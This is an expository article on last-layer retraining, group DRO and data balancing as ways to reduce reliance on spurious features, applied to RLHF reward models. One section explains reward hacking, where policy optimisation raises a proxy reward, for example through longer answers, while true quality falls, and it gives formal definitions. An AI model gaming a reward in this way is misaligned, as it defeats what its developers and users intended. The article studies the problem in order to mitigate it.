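# Last-Layer Retraining and Group Robustness for Reward Models

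## Reward models, spurious features and groups

Last-layer retraining is a way to make a trained neural network depend less on misleading cues in its training data. The engineer freezes every layer except the last and refits that one, usually on a small dataset in which the cues no longer predict the right answer. Researchers developed the method on image and text classifiers. More recently, some have tried it and several related techniques on reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training.

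A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use one because training a language model involves far more responses than people could read. They collect a limited set of judgements from humans or another AI system, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

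### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model, to which the developer adds a last layer with a single output. Everything below that layer is the *backbone*. It turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a long vector of features, $h(x,y)$. The last layer, the *reward head*, takes a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

The training data are *preference pairs*: two responses to one prompt, of which an annotator marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

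$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss on one pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, and ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so the scores have no natural zero.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. These assumptions don't allow for a bias that most annotators share. If most annotators prefer long answers, the fitted model will treat this preference as part of the answers' true value.

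Sun and colleagues also note that preference data are sparse. A chatbot leaderboard that uses the same formula had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a separate score for each one, but a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. Its score therefore has to come from features it shares with other responses. When those features are fixed and the score is linear in them, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on the difference $h(A) - h(B)$. Shared features allow a reward model to score responses that were not in its training data, but they also allow misleading cues to influence the scores.

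Ordinary training changes the backbone and the head together. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the head's vector $w$ stayed close to its starting value of one, while the distance between the features of chosen and rejected responses kept growing. Most of the growth in score gaps therefore came from the backbone, although $w$ could have changed direction without changing length.

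### Spurious and core features

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A gives the right time in one sentence. Response B spends four paragraphs on egg freshness and the choice of pan, then recommends three minutes, which leaves the yolk runny. Response A is better even though it is shorter.

Suppose the backbone computes just two features, correctness (1 for A, 0 for B) and length (1 for A, 4 for B), and the head gives correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1. A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the right answer only a 27% chance of winning. Setting the weight on length to zero changes the scores to 2 and 0 and raises that chance to 88%.

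Correctness here is a *core feature*, a property that the label is meant to measure. Length is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) describes spurious features as auxiliary features that correlate strongly with the label but have no causal link to it. If annotators chose the longer response in most training pairs, the reward model learns a positive weight on length because that lowers the average loss.

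A pair is *aligned* if the spurious feature favours the chosen response and *conflicting* if it favours the rejected one, as length does in the egg question.

No feature is spurious in itself. A good explanation often needs more words than a bad one, so an annotator who picks the longer one may be responding to its content. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this case, in which informativeness makes an answer both better and longer, the reward model learns to use length, and selecting answers with that model then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

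In the egg example, the backbone already computes correctness, and only the last-layer weights are wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), found that real classifiers also often learn the core features, even when the spurious ones are much simpler. This suggests that refitting the last layer alone might be enough.

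### Groups and worst-group accuracy

An average over all examples can hide this kind of failure, since the cue works on most of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divided their data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reported accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird, waterbirds mostly appear over water, and the combinations make four groups. CelebA asks for the hair colour of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" tend to accompany contradiction. Ordinary training gave these results on new examples:

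| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

All three models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples, even in their worst group. They fitted the exceptions but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

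Preference pairs are simpler to divide into groups. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, so a single spurious feature such as length yields two main groups, the aligned pairs and the conflicting pairs. On a test set with 900 aligned pairs and 100 conflicting pairs, a reward model that gets 97% of the aligned pairs and 40% of the conflicting pairs right would have an average accuracy of 91.3%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

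Hong and colleagues report a similar, real case. They tested an eight-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its preference pairs by difficulty. The model scored 88.4% on the easy pairs, 74.0% on the normal ones and 47.8% on the hard ones, where the responses differ only subtly, giving an overall score of 70.1%. The overall score hides the weak subset in the same way, although these subsets are not groups in Sagawa's sense because difficulty is not a spurious feature.

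### Two ways to use a reward

In *best-of-N* selection the language model stays as it is. It generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, which researchers then call the *policy*, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective contains a penalty for drift:

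$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

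Best-of-N also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which depends only on N. This is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for N = 16 and about 8 for N = 8,192. These values do not compare well across methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Rewarding a spurious feature can therefore shift the policy strongly towards responses that have it. In the egg example, with $\beta = 0.5$, each extra unit of length multiplies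 a response's relative probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, regardless of what the extra words say.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both lead to responses unlike those in the training pairs, which are mostly typical outputs of the models that generated them. Best-of-8,192 keeps the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses, and annotators will have seen few responses that extreme. Reinforcement learning can move further from the training pairs, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed. The responses used to test a reward model (the audit distribution) therefore differ from those that an optimised policy produces (the policy-induced distribution).

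Reward models perform worse on unfamiliar responses. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on outputs from 17 language models and measured how well the reward models' rankings agreed with those of a stronger reference model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On new prompts, one reward model scored 0.705 when the responses came from the same 17 language models and 0.587 when they came from four unfamiliar ones.

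### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward score without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. Gao and colleagues made the effect measurable by replacing human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled the comparisons, they trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and they optimised against the proxies while watching the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the formula

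$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the start; it acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

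Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses leaving the range of the training data. They again use length as the example. Within the training pairs, a longer answer may always be better, and the reward model extends this rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises with the proxy.

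Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how large a loss of true reward they require. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and call it hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this last condition as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $J_r$ is expected true reward and $\tilde r$ is the proxy.

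The choice of definition affects what counts as a success. A policy's true reward might rise from 0 to 1 and then fall to 0.6 while its proxy reward keeps rising. The proxy then fails Skalse's test, because more proxy reward brought less true reward. It passes Laidlaw's test if the policy has reached the proxy's optimum by that point, because 0.6 is still better than the starting value of 0. For a chatbot, the looser everyday sense is often the useful one, because answers can keep getting longer while their quality stays the same.

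More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, the full range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. For the smallest proxies, a plain $\log M$ fits about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either fit, avoiding reward hacking by collecting more comparisons of the same sort would be expensive.

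### Shortcuts in trained reward models

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova measured which shortcuts reward models pick up from human preference data. They used about 58,000 preference pairs from PRISM, with responses from 21 language models, and about 137,000 from Community Alignment, with responses from a single model. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a reward model with a one-billion-parameter backbone, holding out a different set of users each time, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of 5. For each pair, they took the average probability that the 20 copies trained on it gave to the correct choice and subtracted the average for the other 5. A large difference means that a reward model gets the pair right only by memorising it.

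To find out what such pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a small network that predicts these quantities from properties of the responses and the users. The results are associations and do not show what happens inside the reward models. The researchers also trained for three passes over the data because they wanted to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. A reward model in normal use probably memorises less. A smaller run with a three-billion-parameter backbone gave similar results.

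In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward model never receives this information and has to infer it from style. It learned to give higher scores to the models that users generally liked, and it memorised the pairs in which a less popular model won. In Community Alignment, pairs from users with at most a secondary education stood out for memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the reward models had apparently memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

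By contrast, length and other measures of complexity had more than twice as much influence on performance for unseen PRISM pairs as for pairs in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. The reward models handled new pairs well when the longer response was the chosen one, and had to memorise the pairs where it was not. Many of the most heavily memorised pairs had a brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the Waterbirds classifier had near-perfect accuracy on exceptions in the training data and 60% on new ones. A developer who checks for length bias on the training pairs will therefore tend to underestimate it.

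## Retraining the last layer of a classifier

The Waterbirds classifier's poor accuracy on its worst group could come from the backbone or the last layer. The backbone might compute features of the background and almost none of the bird, in which case changing the last layer would not help. Or it might compute features of both, while the last layer gives the background too much weight. Most earlier researchers blamed the features, so they retrained the whole network.

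In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson attributed classifiers' reliance on spurious correlations to the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, they retrained only that layer in ordinary classifiers, a procedure they called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It came close to or beat the best methods of the time on four standard benchmarks.

### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

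1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the backbone. Run each held-out example through the backbone once, save its features, and rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the held-out examples: all of the smallest group, and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
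4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

For a problem with two classes, written $c_i = +1$ and $c_i = -1$, step 4 minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-c_i (w \cdot h(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the frozen feature vector of example $i$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out data, chose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on everything.

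In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of images. In the balanced subset from step 3, it matches in only half, so putting weight on the background no longer lowers the loss.

The penalty matters because the held-out sets are small. A balanced subset of Waterbirds has about 500 images, while the backbone, a standard image network (ResNet-50), computes 2,048 features. A linear layer can therefore fit the subset perfectly in many ways, including some that rely on chance patterns in the sample. The penalty, known as $\ell_1$, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging three fits on CelebA raised accuracy to 88.6%, from about 85% for a single fit.

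Balancing the held-out data requires labels for the spurious feature. For Waterbirds these are already known, because the researchers chose the backgrounds. For MultiNLI, a search for a few negation words is enough. Other features need human annotators, which is expensive when some groups are rare. The held-out part of CelebA has 19,867 photographs, of which only 182 show blond men. A balanced subset needs 728 photographs, but to find those 182 men an annotator would have to record the gender of all 3,056 blond people. Later methods need fewer labels.

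The new layer should also be trained on examples that the backbone has not trained on. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with a balanced subset of held-out data, but 80.7% when they drew the subset from the training data. They attribute the difference to a shift in the features. A backbone that has already fitted a rare training example computes different features for it than for a new example from the same group, so the new layer learns from features that differ from those of new examples. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorise many of their exceptional pairs, which is a reason to expect the same problem in reward models.

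### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues ran tests on the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of one of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups.

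| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, after DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, and they fall because the spurious feature helps on data with that mix of groups. On Waterbirds, the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time. A classifier that ignores it loses about four points of average accuracy and gains 18 points in the worst group. The gain on MultiNLI is smaller, and a quarter of the examples in its worst group are still misclassified.

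Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds here, against 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, because this measure is very sensitive to training settings. It ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% across eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and similar settings. After DFR, the same eight networks scored between 88.0% and 93.1%, so the settings had evidently changed the last layer much more than the information in the features.

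Retraining more of the network on the balanced held-out data did not help, because a few hundred images are enough to fit a linear layer but too few to learn the features beneath it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with only the last layer retrained, 87.2% with the last two layers, 83.0% with the last block of layers and 77.8% with the whole network trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, training the whole network from scratch gave only 35.6%.

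### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

These benchmarks exaggerate a single spurious correlation, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. To study backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts some of these photographs into nine broad classes. They fitted one last layer to the original photographs and another to images that combined objects with random backgrounds.

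Changing the background left the prediction unchanged for 87.5% of images when the last layer was fitted to the original images. Including random backgrounds in the fitting data raised this share to 92.4%. The network still classified 11.2% of mixed images by their background, down from 14.8%.

The texture test gave a more limited result. Image networks often recognise objects by texture where people would use shape. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The *shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a version of ImageNet in which an artistic filter had destroyed the original textures, the shape bias rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those filtered images gives 81.4%.

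Refitting the last layer therefore covered about a fifth of that distance. It also lowered accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on a mixture of normal and filtered images gave a better compromise, with a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%. The new layer can put more weight on shape features that the backbone already computes, but it can't create better ones.

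### Had the backbone already learned the core features?

Higher accuracy after refitting is some evidence that the backbone had learned to recognise birds. For more direct evidence, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Waterbirds classifiers on the same birds against a plain grey background, without changing the last layer. A classifier trained on the usual data, with its 95% correlation between bird and background, scored 73.8% in its worst group on normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the correlation in training was perfect, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A classifier trained only on birds against grey did only slightly better on the grey images, scoring 95.5%.

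The pattern was similar when the task was reversed, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature. A network trained with a perfect correlation between the two scored 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on images of the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The network thus processed the two almost independently and added the results in the last layer, so changing that layer's weights should work.

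A harder test used images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top half predicted the label perfectly during training, the networks used only that half and scored 0% on test images where the two halves indicated different labels. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to about 99% for the 7s and 9s.

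A network can score well after refitting even if the original training did not teach it the core feature, because features learned for one task often serve another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training backbones on the top halves alone and then fitting a last layer to the complete images. These backbones scored 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Backbones trained on complete images with a perfect correlation did about equally well on clothes and vehicles, so those two results are little evidence of what they had learned from the bottom halves. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the backbones trained on complete images did better than the top-half backbones on all three datasets.

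Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the minority groups from the backbone's training data and used examples from those groups only to refit the last layer. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, where they had removed all the blond men, and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. The backbone can evidently learn useful core features without minority-group examples, but the last layer needs them because they are the only examples in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

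DFR's result on Waterbirds depends heavily on pretraining. The backbones in the main experiments were all pretrained on ImageNet. When the backbone was trained from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few training images to learn good features from, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. An ImageNet backbone that was never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that ImageNet training produces good bird features and that ordinary training on a biased dataset does not destroy them.

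### Group DRO and balanced data

Sagawa and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2019, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which changes the objective for the whole network. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

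where the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and reaches it when all the weight is on the worst group. In practice the training algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and updates the network on the weighted loss. The weights then shift as different groups fall behind. In ordinary training, waterbirds on land have little influence, because they make up only 1.2% of the data. Under group DRO they can receive most of the weight.

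With standard settings, the new objective raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The networks still fitted almost all their training examples, so the loss was close to zero in every group and weighting the groups differently made little difference.

To make group DRO work, Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights (10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% for ordinary training. A network limited in this way has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the small groups, where they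 add least to the average loss.

Models also generalize less well on small groups. In one Waterbirds run, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training gives small groups more weight.

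The best worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues quote for group DRO are 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR is within about 1.5 points of these on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. DFR takes much less compute, because developers usually have to train the full network several times to find good settings for group DRO. It also needs group labels only for the held-out data. The comparison favours DFR in one respect, since it fits its last layer to held-out examples that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

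An even simpler alternative is to balance the data and then train the whole network as usual. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of doing this. Subsampling discards examples until every group matches the smallest in size, while reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, but it gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, subsampling reached 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. Subsampling was also about seven times faster.

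MultiNLI was the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and 68.9% for subsampling. Only about 7% of the training pairs in MultiNLI contain a negation word, so the spurious feature is minor, yet subsampling discards about 96% of the data to remove it. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the loss of data cancels the benefit. DFR avoids most of this loss because only its last layer depends on balanced data, and its 74.7% falls between the results for subsampling and group DRO.

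Subsampling was also less sensitive to training settings than reweighting. Without strong penalties or early stopping, reweighting lost an average of 12 points of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 10.3 and subsampling lost 1.5. For linear models, this is because a logistic regression with no penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin when it can separate the classes perfectly. Giving some examples more weight does not move that boundary, but removing examples can. This may also be why DFR works best with subsampled data. A last layer refitted with reweighting on the held-out part of CelebA reached only 67.7%, although that version also lacked the penalty and the averaging.

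Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues used group-labelled held-out data to tune ordinary training for worst-group accuracy, that accuracy reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, far above the usual baselines. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer who adds group labels to a held-out set to select a model already has most of what DFR needs.

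### Better features or a better last layer?

Group DRO trains the entire network, so it could in principle improve the backbone's features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tests this by training networks with several methods, freezing their backbones, and fitting a new last layer on each with DFR. If group DRO produces better features, its advantage should remain after DFR.

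The table gives worst-group accuracies for ordinary training and for group DRO with early stopping. CivilComments has only four groups here, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its groups are regions of the world.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
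|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Before refitting, group DRO beats ordinary training by up to 47 points. Afterwards it leads by at most 1.7 points, and ordinary training is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and CivilComments. DFR also barely improves the group DRO models, except on FMOW, where the held-out and test images are more recent than the training images and a new last layer can adapt to the change. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by finding better weights for the last layer.

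The need for early stopping seems to have the same cause. Without it, group DRO scored 66.3% on CelebA, but retraining the last layer raised this to 90.4%. Late in training, the last layer relied more on the spurious feature, while the backbone still contained the core information.

The backbone also kept the spurious information. Izmailov and colleagues fitted last layers that predicted the spurious feature instead of the label. On MultiNLI, training on the task made negation easier to detect, raising worst-group accuracy for this prediction from 69.9% to 83.6%. DFR reduces the weight on such information but leaves it in the backbone, so any later training of the last layer on biased data could make the classifier rely on it again.

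The choice of pretrained network affected the features far more than the training method did. With ConvNeXt, a newer image network, ordinary training followed by DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer raised the accuracy of the language model BERT-Base from 66.1% to 73.8%, and that of the stronger DeBERTa-Large from 81.2% to 84.8%. DeBERTa-Large gained less, but even before retraining it was more accurate than BERT-Base was afterward. If reward models follow this pattern, retraining the last layer will help the strongest pretrained networks least.

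A high score after refitting shows that the frozen features contain the core information in a form that a linear layer can use. A low score is harder to interpret. The features may lack the information or contain it in a form that no linear layer can use, or the refitting may have missed it. Izmailov and colleagues point out that DFR is not guaranteed to find the best linear classifier. A high score also applies only to the backbone and the spurious feature that the researchers tested. The results above range from near-perfect for handwritten digits to barely better than guessing for Waterbirds without pretraining. None of these classifiers compared two answers to a question, so a separate test is needed to show whether a reward model's backbone separates correctness from length or from flattery.

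The procedure needs examples from every group, which some datasets lack. Izmailov and colleagues also studied networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with this condition already had a chest drain, a tube that treats it, and the networks learned to rely on the tube. The data contained no known examples of healthy patients with a drain, so they could not form a balanced set and fitted the last layer to all the held-out images instead. For the worse of the two groups of sick patients, the probability that the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%. Preference data would have the same gap if annotators had chosen the longer response in every pair, since there would be no conflicting pairs to balance the aligned ones.

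## Retraining with fewer labels, and where it falls short

DFR needs labels for the spurious feature to balance its held-out data. Later experiments on classifiers tested how much of this labelling is necessary. Other experiments applied DFR to medical images, very small datasets and data with several spurious features, with less success.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retrained last layers on held-out data with different degrees of balance. One version used the data as they were. Another balanced only the classes, so that blond and non-blond people counted equally in CelebA. Balancing the classes requires no labels for the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracies, and its first row shows the result of training the whole network on all the data with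 balanced classes.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer, balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Refitting on unbalanced data gave a lower worst-group accuracy than the first row on every dataset except Waterbirds. Waterbirds differs because its held-out images show land and water equally often within each class. On average across the four datasets, refitting with balanced classes reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, and refitting on unbalanced data reached 76%.

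Balancing the classes also changes the group proportions. In CelebA's held-out data, only about 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair. Once the blond class counts for half the total, about 11% of the men are blond, and being male still predicts the label, but less strongly. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, and class balancing made no difference there.

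Preference data resemble MultiNLI in this respect. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label, so the classes are balanced by construction. Balancing classes therefore can't increase the share of conflicting pairs, and a developer has to find them another way.

The groups in the retraining set don't have to be exactly equal in size. LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others from the same class. With only a quarter of the worst-group examples left, retraining still achieved an average of 67% of the balanced set's improvement over ordinary training. Some of that improvement came from class balancing, which the ordinary training lacked.

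LaBonte and colleagues also trained the network on 95% of an existing dataset and refit the last layer on the remaining 5%, with balanced classes in both steps. Compared with training the network on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on three of the datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

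### Why retraining worked on imbalanced data

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause, starting from a hypothesis about *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features could perform poorly on small groups. The features of held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so refitting the last layer on them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Under some conditions, that boundary also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

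To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the spread between class averages, $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger})$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The value would be zero under complete collapse, but it did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

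The part about margins also failed. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was still some distance from the widest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

To test group balance directly, Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out data had the higher ratio. The resulting worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the held-out data's ratio, and the correlation between the two accuracies exceeded 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Results on MultiNLI were slightly worse as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this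 by citing an earlier finding that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

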